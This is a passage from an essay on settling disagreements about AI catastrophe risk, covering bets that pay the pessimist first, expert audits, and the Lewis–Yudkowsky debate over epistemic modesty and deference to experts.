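Bets give people a reason to state their real opinions, but nobody can collect on a bet after a catastrophe. The usual remedy is to pay the pessimist first. Suppose that Sam gives Ruth $100 now, and she promises to pay him back a larger sum, adjusted for inflation, if there has been no catastrophe in ten years. If money otherwise grows by 2 per cent a year above inflation, Ruth, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20.8 per cent, should accept any repayment below $154. Sam, who puts it at 1.0 per cent, should accept any above $123.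 At $140, each would expect to gain.

The range is narrow enough that Sam's doubts about whether Ruth will pay could easily rule out a deal. Even a large bet would show only that both were sincere. Sam and Ruth would learn more from many bets on events in the next year or two. Those bets would show which of them has the better feel for AI, though not whose intuition about a catastrophe is better.

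Gregory Lewis describes a bet that suits disputes over withheld facts. A sceptic and somebody with an unorthodox view agree on an expert to study the case, and whoever wrongly predicted the expert's reaction pays the fee. Ruth and Sam could do this with an auditor who has promised to keep the tests secret. If Ruth's own promise of confidentiality would allow this and she still refuses, Sam has some reason to think her facts are weaker than she says.

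### Should a third person discount both sides or defer to one?

Until auditors or forecasts settle more of the dispute, anyone forming an opinion has to decide how to treat claims she can't check. In 2017, Gregory Lewis and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI, published opposite advice on questions like this.

Lewis defends a strong form of what he calls epistemic modesty. He thinks that in almost every case a person should believe roughly what an idealised consensus of experts would support, and give her own conviction no more weight than one other peer's. When peers can't discuss their reasons, neither has a principled reason to think "I know something that they don't" is more plausible than the reverse.

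He thinks people can give private evidence some weight, but that anyone who has it should ask what the experts would think if they saw it, and then discount the answer, because people overrate their own discoveries. Many people who think their evidence is new are wrong, and the experts may already know about it and think it weak. The natural test is to publish the evidence and see whether the experts' views shift. If they hardly shift, its owner should conclude that the evidence was weaker than it seemed.

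On this view, a third person should discount Ruth's and Sam's claims equally, which leaves the third person's estimate at 5 per cent. When experts are as divided as they are on AI, Lewis would advise her to put little confidence in any answer.

Lewis also warns against counting an opinion twice. Suppose Adam is 80 per cent sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, who was 40 per cent sure, moves to 60 after hearing him. If Charlie averages their stated opinions with his own, he counts Adam one and a half times. Lewis's solution is to keep two figures, one for how things look to you and one for what you believe after hearing everybody else, and to tell other people the first. If AI researchers did this, it would help a third person weighing their opinions a good deal, since many of them read the same essays and talk to one another.

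Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* attacks modesty. He objects to the argument that you can't trust your own way of reasoning because a crank would also call his good. He replies that people should use everything they know about themselves, including particular facts about how they reason, not only their belief that they reason well. Like the externalist defending the sober roommate, he appeals to dreaming. If you could use only your belief that you are awake, which many dreamers share, you would have to put the chance that you are dreaming now at about a third, which is absurd.

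This is a good reply on behalf of the person who is awake, but it doesn't much help a third person. Suppose she hears two voices through a wall, both claiming to be awake, and knows that one belongs to a man talking in his sleep. She can't use the difference between their experiences to tell which. She has to use something she can observe, such as whether either of them answers a question. An onlooker likewise can't observe Ruth's and Sam's private grounds. Yudkowsky's argument may allow Ruth to rely on hers, but it doesn't give the onlooker a reason to believe her.

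His own example of deferring to someone fits this. He and a colleague, Anna Salamon, disagreed about how to teach people to give up on failed projects. He wanted a carefully written script, and she wanted to improvise a class and see what happened. She had heard and understood his reasons and still disagreed. Judging the dispute in his usual way, he trusted himself and spent two months on a script that failed. After that he hesitated to disagree with her, because she had been right when he expected her to be wrong. He found that out only because they ran the class.

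He also warns against distrusting experts too much. In the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World*, he writes that a sloppy person will find expert failure everywhere, whether or not it is there. This warning is useful to both sides of the AI dispute, since each can attribute the other's confidence to money, fashion or a sheltered circle of friends.

Lewis and Yudkowsky aren't quite arguing about the same view. A commenter on the essay, which Lewis posted to the LessWrong forum as Thrasymachus, didn't want readers to assume that Yudkowsky was attacking only that strong version of modesty. But they do differ over whether a modest person can avoid relying on her own judgment. Yudkowsky asks why the modest don't believe in God, as most people do. Lewis puts the probability that God exists at about 10 per cent, because most believers didn't reach their belief independently and better-informed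 people tend to be atheists. But somebody has to decide who is better informed, and Lewis admits that choosing the right experts can start to look like judging the question itself.

The same difficulty arises with AI. A third person who defers to AI experts will be more worried than one who defers to superforecasters, so she has to choose between them, or weight them, before she can apply modesty. She can make the choice less arbitrary by splitting the question. METR has seen evidence that she hasn't about how fast AI is speeding up its own development, and its staff changed their minds on seeing it, so she has a reason to defer to METR over her own guess about that speed. Neither the employees nor the superforecasters have a record that would justify deferring to them on whether it will end in catastrophe, so she has to rely on the public arguments for that part.
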